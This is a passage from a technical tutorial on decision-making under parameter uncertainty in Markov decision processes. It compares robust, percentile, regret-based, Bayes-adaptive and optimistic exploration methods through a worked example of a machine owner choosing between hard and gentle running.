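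The program gathers data with a different policy from the one it recommends. It computes the exploration policy using the most favorable probabilities in each interval, and the recommended policy using the least favorable.

Their update rule treats each end of an interval as a belief backed by n imaginary observations. After N real ones, of which k had the outcome in question, an end at P moves to:

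(n × P + k) / (n + N)

The program uses a smaller n when the observed frequencies conflict with the old intervals than when they agree, so that a mistaken interval loses influence sooner. In the experiments, n started at 10 for agreement and 5 for conflict, and rose by N after each update.

For the machine, the starting interval is 0.02 to 0.2. The log with one break in 20 periods agrees with this interval and narrows it to 1.2/30 to 3/30, or 0.04 to 0.10. The lowest value of hard running is now 52.6, still less than 60. If a second log shows 20 more periods and no breaks, it conflicts with the lower limit of 0.04. The interval then moves to 0.022 to 0.056, the lowest value of hard running rises to 66.7, and the robust policy switches to hard running.

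That 66.7 should not be called a guarantee, because these intervals have no stated probability of containing the true value. After the first log, the interval excluded both 0.02 and 0.2, the only values the owner at first thought possible. A 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for one break in 40 periods reaches up to 0.13, where hard running is worth 45.8. An owner who relied on that interval would keep running the machine gently until she had seen about 73 periods with a single break.

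Suilen and colleagues also tested intervals with a confidence guarantee based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average. The published formula divided each interval's width by the number of transitions, which would make the intervals narrower as the model grows. Their later version corrects this by dividing the permitted error rate instead.

The 2022 experiments ran 100 repetitions of each of six small problems, including a slippery grid, an aircraft avoiding a collision and two betting games. They also tested point-estimate planning and UCRL2, a 2010 reinforcement-learning algorithm that Suilen and colleagues adapted to produce robust policies. The updating intervals were the first to reach an optimal policy in every problem, and UCRL2 was the slowest. In a chain of 30 states where a failed step sends the agent back to the start, both kinds of interval led to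 bad choices after about five runs but recovered by about 100, while UCRL2 recovered only after 100,000.

In a betting game with a win probability of just 0.2, the robust policies did well from the start because refusing to bet was both cautious and correct. Point estimates led to losing bets until almost 10,000 runs. They also often overestimated how well the policy would perform, whereas the interval methods usually underestimated it.

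In another test, the experimenters swapped the transition probabilities partway through. Only the updating intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap, and they adapted faster with a low cap on n. The cap stops old evidence from outweighing new evidence, but it slows convergence if the probabilities don't change.

All this assumes that the program can sample the real system freely and start again after a failure, which suits a simulator. The machine's owner could use the method with tests on other machines, but exploring optimistically on her own machine would mean running it hard. More recent work, such as Schnitzer and colleagues' use of shared parameters, has focused on learning more from each observation. A similar idea helps when no new data can be collected.

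### Do no worse than the old policy

Sometimes the planner has only records of how an existing policy performed, and no chance to experiment. She may then care less about the worst case than about not making things worse. Safe policy improvement states this as a requirement on the new policy:

Pr( V_new ≥ V_old − ζ ) > 1 − δ

Here ζ (zeta) is the loss she will tolerate and δ is the probability of exceeding it. One of the most widely used methods, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), sets a minimum number of observations for each action in each state. If an action falls below the minimum in some state, the new policy chooses it there with the same probability as the old policy. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action that looks best in the nominal model among those that meet the minimum.

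SPIBB differs from worst-case planning because it keeps the old policy's risks wherever there are too few records to judge them. Suppose a previous operator ran the machine hard in one period out of ten, chosen at random, and left 20 records of hard running and 180 of gentle running. If SPIBB needs at least 100 records of an action before changing how often the policy takes it, the new policy must keep running the machine hard exactly one period in ten. On a fragile machine, this policy is worth 54.2, while never running hard is worth 60.

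The formal guarantee is also very loose. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the best known bound on ζ for a chosen minimum. For the machine, with a minimum of 200 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 820, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Reducing ζ to 10 would take about 1.4 million observations of each uncertain action. (Both figures leave out a correction for how much better the new policy looks in the nominal model.) In practice, users pick the minimum by hand.

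Engelen and colleagues try to make better use of the records by pooling the counts of actions whose probabilities follow identical formulas, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. More actions then reach the minimum count, so the new policy can change them.

They also remove actions that cannot be optimal before looking at any data. For each state, they compute the value if the worst possible next state always follows, and again if the best one does. They can remove an action if its best-case value is below the state's worst-case value. For example, selling the working machine for 20 could never be optimal, because running it gently is certain to be worth 60. They would have to keep hard running, because its best case is 100.

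A more exact test works with the formulas themselves, using a general-purpose logic solver. On a small grid problem, one solver took six hours to establish that it could not remove any actions, and another had given no answer after twelve hours.

The two simpler techniques did much better. Across five test problems, with 1,024 repetitions each, they reduced the data needed to reach a given performance, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. Pooling helped in four of the problems and removing actions helped in two. Both helped in a taxi problem, where combining them worked best.

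The main drawback is not visible in the averages. In three of the problems, the worst 10 per cent or 1 per cent of repetitions performed worse than the old policy. Pooling made these losses more severe because a single wrong estimate affected every action that shared the formula. All the losses stayed within the permitted ζ, but this is weak reassurance for the taxi problem, where ζ was about 2,895. A higher minimum worked better. In rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, raising it from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the losses, and pooling still saved data.

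## Plan for a chosen level of confidence

Worst-case planning takes no account of how probable the bad models are. Delage and Mannor proposed a criterion that does. The planner chooses a probability ε (epsilon) of disappointment that she is willing to accept, and then looks for the policy with the highest value that she can otherwise rely on:

maximise y over all policies π and numbers y, subject to Pr( V_π ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε

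This is the percentile criterion. V_π, the value of policy π, is uncertain because the parameters are uncertain, and the probability comes from their posterior. The planner has confidence 1 − ε that the policy is worth at least y.

Suppose the machine's owner wants 90 per cent confidence. Running hard is worth 84.75 or 35.71 with equal probability, so the most she can rely on is 35.71. Running gently is worth 60 in either case, so she runs the machine gently. If 50 per cent confidence is enough, she can rely on 84.75 from running hard and would choose that, but at 51 per cent she would run the machine gently again.

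The maintenance log with one break in 20 periods raised her probability that the machine is sturdy to 0.83. This changes the choice at intermediate levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Gentle | Hard, before the log | Hard, after the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 84.75 | 84.75 |
| 80% | 60 | 35.71 | 84.75 |
| 90% | 60 | 35.71 | 35.71 |

Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that ε = 0 gives the best worst case and ε = 0.5 gives the best median. They suggest a small value in practice, such as 0.05. Choosing a value above 0.5 is optimistic, because the policy will probably not reach the result it was picked for.

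The jumps in the table come from having only two possible models. If the owner instead starts by treating every p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the same log gives a smooth posterior. She can then be 40 per cent confident that hard running is worth at least 63.1, 50 per cent confident of at least 58.6 and 90 per cent confident of at least 39.1. Hard running beats gentle running only if she asks for less than about 47 per cent confidence. So y depends on her prior as well as on the confidence level she picks.

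The criterion covers only parameter uncertainty, because V_π is already an average over chance. Even a sturdy machine may break in its first hard period and return far less than y. *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) defends separating parameter uncertainty from chance with the example of the mail-order catalogue company. Chance variation in individual purchases largely averages out over 1.7 million customers, but a wrong parameter affects all of them at once. The defence is weaker for an owner with a single machine, since she bears both kinds of risk.

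### Uncertain rewards with a normal distribution

One version of the problem is easy to solve. Suppose that the planner knows the transition probabilities and that her beliefs about the rewards follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy uses action a in state s. The policy's value is then the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a), which is linear in the unknown rewards. A weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is itself normal, so the planner needs only its mean and standard deviation. If her beliefs about the rewards are independent, with means μ(s, a) and standard deviations σ(s, a), the value she can rely on is:

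y = Σ x(s, a) × μ(s, a) − z × √( Σ x(s, a)² × σ(s, a)² )

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability 1 − ε. It is 0 at 50 per cent confidence, 1.28 at 90 per cent and 2.33 at 99 per cent.

The planner can search over the numbers x directly instead of over policies. These numbers must be non-negative, and the visits to each state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the visits that arrive from a previous state. These constraints are linear and the square-root penalty is the length of a vector, so the problem is a second-order cone program, for which efficient solvers exist. The policy then uses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total visits to s.

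At 50 per cent confidence the penalty is zero, and the planner solves the nominal model. If ε is above 0.5, z is negative, so the penalty becomes a bonus for uncertainty. The problem is then no longer convex, which makes it harder to solve.

The penalty can make it worthwhile to mix actions. Suppose the owner can run her machine gently with either of two lubricants, neither of which can break it. She believes each earns 6 per period with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the two estimates are independent. If she always uses one lubricant, the value has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so at 90 per cent confidence she can rely on 47.2. If she flips a coin each period to choose between them, the standard deviation falls to 7.1 and she can rely on 50.9. A worst-case planner with a separate interval for each lubricant would see no benefit from mixing, because both could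 be at the bottom of their intervals.

Mannor illustrates the method with a machine-replacement problem that uses costs instead of rewards. The machine passes through 50 states as it wears, and in each state the operator can repair it or keep using it. Ordinary use has a mean cost of 0 with a variance of 0.01, and most repairs have a mean cost of 130 with a variance of 1. Two costs at the worn-out end are less certain, one with a mean of 130 and a variance of 20, and the other with a mean of 100 and a variance of 800.

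If only those two costs are compared, the preferred level of confidence could change a maintenance plan. The second cost is lower by 30 on average. At 90 per cent confidence, their upper limits are nearly equal, at 135.7 for the first and 136.2 for the second. At 99 per cent, the limits are 140.4 and 165.8, so a cautious operator would choose the first despite its higher average.

Mannor compared the distribution of total discounted cost under the policy for 99 per cent confidence with the distributions under a nominal policy and a robust one. The plotted totals lie between about 0.5 and 3.5, which is small compared with a repair bill of 130, presumably because the machine wears out so slowly that discounting shrinks the bill. If repair costs are normally distributed, the cone program finds exactly the policy with the best 99 per cent limit, so the comparison measures how much worse the limits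 of the other two policies are. It cannot test whether real repair costs are normally distributed.

### Why the general problem is hard

In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are "highly intractable". The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method's running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. According to Mannor, the problem is NP-hard even when the planner knows all the transition probabilities, if the beliefs about the rewards can take any form.

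To get a sense of the difficulty, suppose a planner has 100 equally likely models and wants 90 per cent confidence. Her policy may do badly in any ten of them, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten. It has to do well in the other 90, where the parameters of different states are linked, so she can't work out the worst case one state at a time. Many problems with as many combinations have shortcuts, so the count doesn't prove that this one is hard, but the NP-hardness result suggests that it has no general shortcut.

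For transition probabilities with Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor maximised an approximation to the posterior average instead of the percentile. The approximation is the value in the nominal model plus a second-order correction for the curvature of the value function, which Mannor and colleagues had derived earlier. In 2007, Mannor considered this feasible for about 1,000 states.

Maximising an average can come close to maximising a percentile because the two cannot be far apart when the posterior is narrow. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the value that a policy reaches with 90 per cent confidence is at most three standard deviations below its mean. For any ε up to 0.5, it is also at most one standard deviation above it. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as data accumulate. Delage and Mannor's theorem accordingly limits the loss to the order of

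1 / √(ε × N)

where N is the smallest number of recorded transitions for any state and action. Moving from 90 to 99 per cent confidence takes ten times as much data for the same accuracy. The formula also leaves out a constant, which can be large when γ is close to 1.

The approximation therefore works when there are plenty of data on every action, which is when the planner needs it less. The policy it recommends doesn't depend on ε. Before the log was found, the exact posterior average was slightly higher for hard running, and an owner who wanted 90 per cent confidence but chose by that average could have relied on only 35.71.

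### A robust policy as a stand-in

A robust MDP gives a guarantee with any amount of data if the posterior is sound. The planner builds an uncertainty set that contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − ε and finds the robust policy for that set. She can then use the policy's lowest value across the models in the set as y. For example, after the log, an owner who wants 80 per cent confidence can use a set that contains only p = 0.02, because its posterior probability is 0.83.

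The best achievable y may be higher than this guarantee. Behzadian and colleagues show that the difference is at most 1 / (1 − γ) times the largest "span" of the sets. The span for one state and action is the gap between the highest and lowest expected values of the next step that the set allows. This bound can be very loose. For the machine with p from 0.02 to 0.2, it is 97, even though the robust policy achieves the best possible guarantee at 90 per cent confidence.

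But the bound leads to a useful rule for designing sets, which is to make them narrow in the directions that affect value. Behzadian and colleagues give an example with one decision and three outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1. Moving probability between the first two outcomes doesn't change the expected reward, so the set can be wide in that direction and needs to be narrow only in the probability of the third. Earlier methods used a ball around the mean with equal width in all directions, and aimed for the smallest volume. Behzadian and colleagues choose the weights that define the ball's shape to reduce the span, and report significantly better guarantees in their experiments.

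Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much the ordinary ball lowers the guaranteed payoff in the same example. At 80 per cent confidence, the worst model in the ball gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.18, and the guaranteed payoff is 0.025. They put the true guarantee at 80 per cent confidence at 0.17. An exact calculation gives 0.153, which is still far above 0.025. The posterior probability that the bad outcome has a probability of 0.18 or more is under 2 per cent, so a planner who asked for 80 per cent confidence in effect gets over 98 per cent.

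The excess grows with the size of the model. A set that contains the true probabilities of many next states at once has to allow for errors in every direction, but a policy's value depends on only one combination of those errors. With plenty of data, the posterior is close to normal, and a set with 80 per cent confidence needs a radius of 3.5 standard deviations for ten next states and 10.5 for 100. A planner who knew in advance which combination mattered would need 0.84 in either case.

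Splitting the permitted error equally among the sets, as is usual for separate intervals, makes this worse. For 90 per cent confidence in a model of 50 states with two actions each, each of the 100 sets must contain the true parameters with probability 0.999.

### Percentiles at every step

Lobo and colleagues avoid building sets. They put the percentile into the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of VaR[ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

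VaR, or value at risk, is a term from finance that here means the largest number that the quantity in brackets reaches or exceeds with the chosen confidence. To compute it, the planner draws many sets of transition probabilities from the posterior. For each action, she computes the expected value of the next step under every draw, sorts the results and reads off the percentile. Repeating this for all states converges to a single solution, as it does for the ordinary equation. The implied uncertainty sets don't grow with the number of next states, because the percentile concerns only the combination of probabilities that matters at that step.

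For the machine this gives the exact answer, since only one probability is unknown. With several unknowns, a percentile at each step isn't the same as a percentile of the total value. In the variant with day and night shifts, suppose now that each shift is dangerous with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Always running hard is worth 100 if neither shift is dangerous, 70.11 if only the night is, 66.79 if only the day is and 52.63 if both are.

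| Confidence | What always running hard reaches | What the step-by-step method gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70.11 | 100 |
| 95% | 66.79 | 52.63 |

At 85 per cent confidence, the step-by-step method treats each shift as safe, because each is safe with probability 0.9. But both are safe with probability only 0.81, so the result is too optimistic. At 95 per cent, the method treats both shifts as dangerous, although the probability of that is only 0.01. The owner would then choose to run gently for 60, even though she could rely on 66.79 from running hard.

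Dividing ε among the states removes the false optimism. If each of S states uses ε/S, the probability that the next step is worse than assumed in at least one state is at most ε. If it is no worse than assumed in every state, the computed value is a true lower bound. In the example, the owner wants 85 per cent confidence overall, so each shift needs 92.5 per cent. The method then treats both shifts as dangerous, and she runs the machine gently, giving up about 10. The sets are smaller than before, but the value given up for the guarantee still rises with the number of states.

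Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that even a better Bellman equation could not compute the percentile exactly. They consider all scores for a policy that depend only on the probability distribution of its value. Under mild technical assumptions, the only such scores that can be calculated step by step are the worst case, the best case and the average. Anyone who wants a percentile has to accept a substitute (such as a separate percentile at each step), add more information to the state, or improve the policy directly by small adjustments.

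Recent work continues to use substitutes. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) applies a percentile at each step for an agent that is still collecting data. It shows that, with a suitably adjusted level, the step-by-step value is a conservative substitute for the posterior percentile of the overall value. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the uncertainty set around the estimated action values instead of the transition probabilities. The sets are structured to keep estimates cautious where data are scarce without making them pessimistic everywhere, which the paper illustrates with another machine-replacement problem.

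### Average over the models, or limit the regret

Even an exact percentile does not measure how bad things get in the ε of cases that the owner has agreed to accept. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that her machine is sturdy. At 90 per cent confidence she runs it hard, and she would do the same even if fragile machines always broke in their first hard period, so that running one hard was worth only 10.

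One remedy is conditional value at risk, the average value over the worst ε of the posterior. At ε = 0.1, that worst tenth is half fragile machines and half sturdy ones. With the original fragile machines, hard running averages 60.23, barely more than gentle running. If fragile machines break at once, hard running averages 47.4, so the owner runs hers gently. Benyamine and colleagues list as an open question whether planners can efficiently compute the best policy for this criterion.

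A planner can also choose a policy without setting a confidence level. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* describes the multi-model MDP of Steimle and colleagues, in which the planner lists several complete models, gives each a weight and looks for the single policy with the highest weighted average value. If the weights are posterior probabilities, this is the usual aim of maximising expected value, which favours hard running both before and after the log.

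That criterion uses every model on the list, including the worst, but a gain of 10 in one model fully offsets an equally likely loss of 10 in another. Benyamine and colleagues note that the problem is also NP-hard if one model applies throughout. If the model were instead redrawn every period, the planner could average the transition probabilities and solve the Bellman equation as usual. For the machine, averaging would give the nominal model again, which undervalues hard running on a machine that stays sturdy or fragile for life.

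Minimax regret needs neither a confidence level nor weights. The regret of a policy under a given model is the difference between the value of the best policy for that model and the value of the policy itself. The planner chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over π the maximum over models P of [ V*(P) − V_π(P) ]

*Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013) contrasts this approach with the more common one of maximising the worst value. The two can give different answers for the machine. Gentle running has the better worst value, 60 compared with 35.71 for hard running. But its largest regret is 24.75, if the machine is sturdy, while the largest regret for hard running is 24.29, if the machine is fragile. Minimax regret therefore selects hard running, by less than half a unit.

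Running the machine hard for three periods and then gently, if it survives, lowers the largest regret to 17.0, which is less than under either fixed policy. If the owner chooses between the two fixed policies by tossing a nearly fair coin, the largest expected regret is 12.3.

Minimax regret is less pessimistic than worst-case planning because it doesn't count losses that no policy could avoid. But it still doesn't use probabilities, so the owner would choose the same one of the two fixed policies even if she were 99 per cent sure that her machine was fragile. Her choice can also depend on options that she rejects. Suppose a dealer offers 62 for the machine if it proves to be fragile and nothing if it proves to be sturdy. Selling would have a regret of 84.75 on a sturdy machine, so she turns the offer down. But the offer raises the best possible value of a fragile machine from 60 to 62, which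 raises the largest regret of hard running to 26.29. The largest regret of gentle running is still 24.75, which is now the smallest of the three options, so she switches from hard to gentle running.

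## Work out what learning by acting would cost

The planning criteria so far treat the planner's beliefs about the parameters as fixed, but some actions produce data that can change those beliefs. The machine's owner learns something about p from each period of hard running, and she can use the result to decide what to do next. To find out what this learning is worth, she has to plan over her future beliefs as well as the machine's future condition.

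### Beliefs as part of the state

A Bayes-adaptive MDP does this by making the beliefs part of the state. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, studied how to solve such models. He defined optimal learning as the behaviour with the highest expected total reward over the agent's whole time in an uncertain world, so rewards lost while learning count in full. The augmented state, or hyperstate, is a pair (s, b), where s is the ordinary state and b is the current posterior. Its Bellman equation is:

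V(s, b) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × V(s′, b′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, a, b) is the transition probability averaged over the beliefs b, and b′ is the posterior after seeing the move from s to s′. With Dirichlet beliefs, b is a table of counts, and each observed transition adds 1 to one entry.

Here, b is just the probability that the machine is sturdy, which starts at 0.5. If the owner runs it hard, the average chance of a break is 0.11. Survival raises b to 0.55, and a break lowers it to 0.09.

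Averaging p in the nominal model gave 50.25 instead of the correct 60.23 because that model keeps the average fixed at 0.11. Averaging gives the correct value here because the average changes with the evidence, falling from 0.11 to 0.101 after one survival and to 0.023 after twenty.

The equation has no separate term for information, so an observation adds value only through V(s′, b′), by allowing better choices later. As *VariBAD* (2019) explains, the optimal agent therefore explores only as far as this raises its expected return. It gives up immediate reward whenever it expects to recover at least as much later, and only then. This balance is exact only relative to the prior. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out that, on average, the agent cannot do better than one that knew the true model from the start.

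### With and without a repair

If a break is permanent, the owner gains nothing from exploring. While she can still choose a speed, she has seen the machine only survive, which strengthens the case for running it hard. She gets evidence against running it hard only when it breaks, and then she has nothing left to decide. Any plan she makes is therefore a schedule of speeds she could have written down on the first day.

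The best schedule is to run hard in every period, which is worth the same 60.23 as before. Running hard for ten trial periods and then gently would be worth 57.2, less than running gently throughout (60) or hard throughout. The trial puts the machine at risk, and the owner then switches to gentle running even if the machine survives, which is evidence that it can withstand hard running.

Now suppose the owner can repair a broken machine at once for 45. She pays in the period of the break and starts the next period with a working machine of the same type. If she runs it hard until the first break and gently afterwards, the value satisfies:

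V = 10 − 45p + 0.9 × [ (1 − p) × V + p × 60 ], and therefore V = (10 + 9p) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

| Plan, with repairs at 45 | Sturdy | Fragile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always hard, repairing every break | 91 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Hard until the first break, then gentle | 86.27 | 42.14 | 64.21 |

She loses 17.86 by exploring if the machine is fragile and gains 26.27 if it is sturdy. Neither fixed speed averages more than 60, so the extra 4.21 comes from changing speed after a break. The gain depends on what she has left after the break. At that moment, a repaired machine that she runs gently is worth 54. If the repair also cost 54, the rule would be worth 60.23 again, as if the break were permanent.

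The first-break rule is simple but not quite optimal. If the machine survives ten or more hard periods before it first breaks, it is still likely enough to be sturdy that she should repair it and keep running it hard. Solving the Bayes-adaptive equation gives an optimal expected value of about 64.6. If her initial probability of "sturdy" were below about 0.40, the best plan would be to run the machine gently for ever, and she would never find out whether it was sturdy.

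The gain can be much larger when failed attempts do little harm. *Beyond Markovian* (2025), a paper about reasoning in language models, considers a tree in which each node has two branches and one of the leaves (end points) holds a prize of 1. The agent doesn't know which leaf has the prize, but it can return to the root after a failure. With ten levels there are 1,024 leaves. A policy that depends only on the current node has an expected return of 1/1,024, while a Bayes-adaptive policy always finds the prize by ruling out each empty leaf and trying another.

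The size of this gap depends on the proof counting only one descent for the memoryless policy. If that policy chose branches at random and also started again after each failure, it would find the prize in about 1,024 descents on average, compared with about 512 for the Bayes-adaptive agent. Being able to return to the root matters more than memory, because without it the Bayes-adaptive agent would also have only one chance in 1,024 of finding the prize.

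### Why exact plans stay small

Bellman and Kalaba proposed planning over hyperstates in 1959. Duff and Barto write in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that, for a Bayesian, this settled the conflict between exploring and exploiting "in principle". In practice, the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon, which Bellman called the problem of the expanding grid. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show that if every state can follow every other, |S|^t hyperstates are reachable after t steps, where |S| is the number of ordinary states. With five states, that is almost 10 million after ten steps and about 95 trillion after twenty. The machine problem is manageable only because a single number describes the owner's beliefs.

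One old shortcut is to plan with the average parameters, act, update the averages and plan again. Duff and Barto trace it to a 1965 report by Cozzolino and colleagues, who already saw that nothing in the method makes the planner try an action that looks bad at first. With repairs available, the owner's average p of 0.11 makes hard running look worth 50.5, so she runs the machine gently. Gentle running produces no data on p, so her estimate never changes, and she gives up 31 if the machine is sturdy.

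A better approximation is Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning. *Planning with Hidden Parameter Polynomial MDPs* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2023) describes it step by step. The planner draws one set of parameters from the posterior and simulates a run under it. It repeats this with fresh draws until time runs out, keeping the average result for each action after each possible history. It then acts in the real world, taking the action with the best average, updates the posterior and starts again. The planner simulates only futures that can follow from the present, and more simulations bring its estimates closer to the true values.

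The planner also needs a posterior to draw from. This is easy if each transition has its own unknown probability, but harder if a few hidden quantities affect many transitions, as with the Mars rover's two satellite channels. Planners usually handle this with a weighted list of sample models, which has to grow exponentially with the number of hidden quantities. Costen and colleagues avoid the list when each transition probability is a polynomial in those quantities. The product of two polynomials is also a polynomial, so Bayes' rule keeps the posterior exact. On two test problems, one of them an underwater glider in uncertain currents, their method produced better plans than sample models did.

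*VariBAD* does most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network on many tasks drawn from the prior. The trained network can then act in a new task without planning. But Ambrogioni (2021), in *Knowledge is Reward*, found such methods very hard to train when rewards are rare, because the benefit of gathering information comes only much later. He therefore credited the agent with the expected future benefit of information as soon as it arrived. In his experiments, agents trained this way learned information-gathering tasks at which standard methods had failed.

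### Optimism towards untried actions

Many learning algorithms use no prior and assume that anything unfamiliar is good. The best-known example is R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). The agent begins with a model in which every action in every state gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives this reward forever. It computes the best plan for this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the optimistic entry with the observed reward and transition frequencies, and plans again.

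While an R-MAX agent follows such a plan, it either takes mostly familiar actions or has a good chance of trying an unfamiliar one. In the first case, its model is accurate for the actions it takes, so the plan earns close to the best possible reward. In the second, it is likely to add to its data on an unfamiliar action, and exploration has to end because the number of actions to learn about is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the best achievable in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, the time a good policy's average reward takes to approach its long-run value, 1/ε and 1/δ.

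Polynomial growth can still mean very large numbers. For two states, a ten-step horizon, rewards up to 10 and ε = 1, the formula in the paper requires about 512 million trials of an action before the agent treats it as familiar. A later analysis by Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, limits the number of steps on which R-MAX acts badly. For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is of the order of:

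S² × A / [ ε³ × (1 − γ)⁶ ]

This bound leaves out logarithmic factors. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million. It covers the worst possible MDP, and Strehl and colleagues accept that it may be too conservative for MDPs that arise in practice.

Interval estimation makes the optimism depend on the data. In the simplest setting, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, the player computes a confidence interval for each machine and plays the one with the highest upper limit. That machine either is good or has a wide interval, which another play will narrow. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) extends the rule to MDPs. The planner solves the robust Bellman equation but takes the maximum over plausible probabilities instead of the minimum. A simpler variant plans with the point estimates and gives each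 action a bonus inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it.

Two planners can therefore use the same interval and make opposite decisions. Based on the maintenance log, running the machine hard could be worth anything from 31 to 99. A worst-case planner compares 31 with 60 and runs it gently, while an optimistic planner compares 99 with 60 and runs it hard.

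An optimistic rule can also take a long time to abandon a bad choice. If a repair costs 45, running the machine hard is better only when p is below 0.089. Suppose the machine breaks in every fifth hard period. An owner who uses 95 per cent intervals will keep running it hard until the lower limit rises above 0.089, which takes about 40 periods and eight repairs, compared with one repair under the first-break rule.

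Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, argues that algorithms with such guarantees explore too much, and that experimenters have usually made them work by choosing settings for which the guarantee no longer holds. He proposes a milder optimism, in which the planner adds h imaginary observations of the best possible outcome to the data on each action. For the owner's log and h = 10, this lowers the estimate of p from 1/20 to 1/30. After n real observations, the effect of the imaginary data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while a confidence interval narrows only in proportion to 1/√n, so the agent stops exploring sooner.

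In 1,000 simulated runs of a five-state chain, where the best rewards lie at the far end and smaller ones can keep the agent at the start, his method earned more per step than four other methods. But with a small h, the agent is no longer guaranteed to come close to the true optimum. It is only guaranteed to come close to the best policy it could find if h more observations moved its model as near to the truth as possible.

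### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling uses a prior but avoids planning over future beliefs. Strens proposed it for MDPs in 2000. The agent draws one complete model from its posterior, solves it as if it were true and follows the resulting policy for a while. It then updates the posterior with what it has seen and draws again. An action that might be excellent will look best in some of the draws, so the agent tries it now and then. As the posterior narrows, the draws become more alike and the agent gradually stops experimenting.

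The owner with even odds draws "sturdy" half of the time, and then runs the machine hard. If it breaks in its first hard period, her chance of drawing "sturdy" falls to one in eleven. If repairs were available, she would still run it hard occasionally, although the exact plan is to stop for good.

According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, Osband and colleagues proved the first bound on the method's Bayesian regret (its regret averaged over the prior) in 2013. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the time elapsed, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The analysis assumes that the task restarts at regular intervals.

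Ambrogioni points out that the agent will never ask a question or consult a map if doing so brings no other benefit. Every action it takes is optimal in the model it has just sampled, and in that model it has nothing left to learn. An owner who followed the method would therefore never pay the laboratory for a test, however cheap it was.

### Why the guarantees fail at a trap

The usual guarantee for optimistic algorithms, known as PAC-MDP (for "probably approximately correct"), limits the number of the agent's mistakes. The agent makes a mistake at time t if its policy is worth more than ε less than the best policy from the state it is in at that moment:

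V_agent(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε

The comparison starts from the agent's current state, even if the agent reached that state through its own error. Suppose breaks are permanent and an agent runs a fragile machine hard until it breaks. Until then, the agent's policy is worth 24.29 less than gentle running, so with ε = 1 it makes a mistake in every period. The machine breaks after five periods on average. Every policy is then worth 0, so the agent makes no more mistakes.

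An agent that ran a sturdy machine gently forever would make a mistake in every period and fail the test. The two agents' losses, measured from the first period, are nearly equal at 24.29 and 24.75. Strehl and colleagues state that the definition does not limit when the agent acts badly or how badly.

Strehl and Littman justify the definition with the example of an agent whose first action sends it to one of two separate worlds, one with large rewards and one with small rewards. If the agent knows nothing at the start, no algorithm can make that choice well, so judging algorithms by the outcome would be unfair. An earlier approach by Fiechter lets the agent return to the start after each trial, which for the owner would mean a new machine after every breakdown.

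Brafman and Tennenholtz handle the problem by scoring a policy by its average reward from the worst starting state. If a machine can break permanently, that state is "broken" and the score is 0, so any behaviour meets their guarantee. They say their results are mainly of interest when every state can be reached from every other.

Their defence is that an agent with no prior knowledge can't tell which first action is the disastrous one. The owner knows that only hard running can break the machine, but R-MAX doesn't use this knowledge. Until it has enough trials, it values hard running at 100, the value of earning 10 per period for ever. If it needs 20 trials, a fragile machine has a 1 per cent chance of surviving them. R-MAX would take the same risk even if the owner were 99 per cent sure that the machine was fragile.

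Posterior sampling does use her prior, but it runs into the same trap more slowly. Each hard period the machine survives makes "sturdy" a more likely draw, and gentle periods don't change the odds. If the business stays open long enough, a fragile machine is certain to break.

The Bayes-adaptive plan does count the loss in full, because it measures discounted income from the first period onward. If the owner is 99 per cent confident that her machine is fragile, the plan is to run it gently. But how well the plan protects her depends on her prior. An owner who wrongly put the probability of a fragile machine at 1 per cent would run hers hard and expect to do well.

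### Use known limits to explore less

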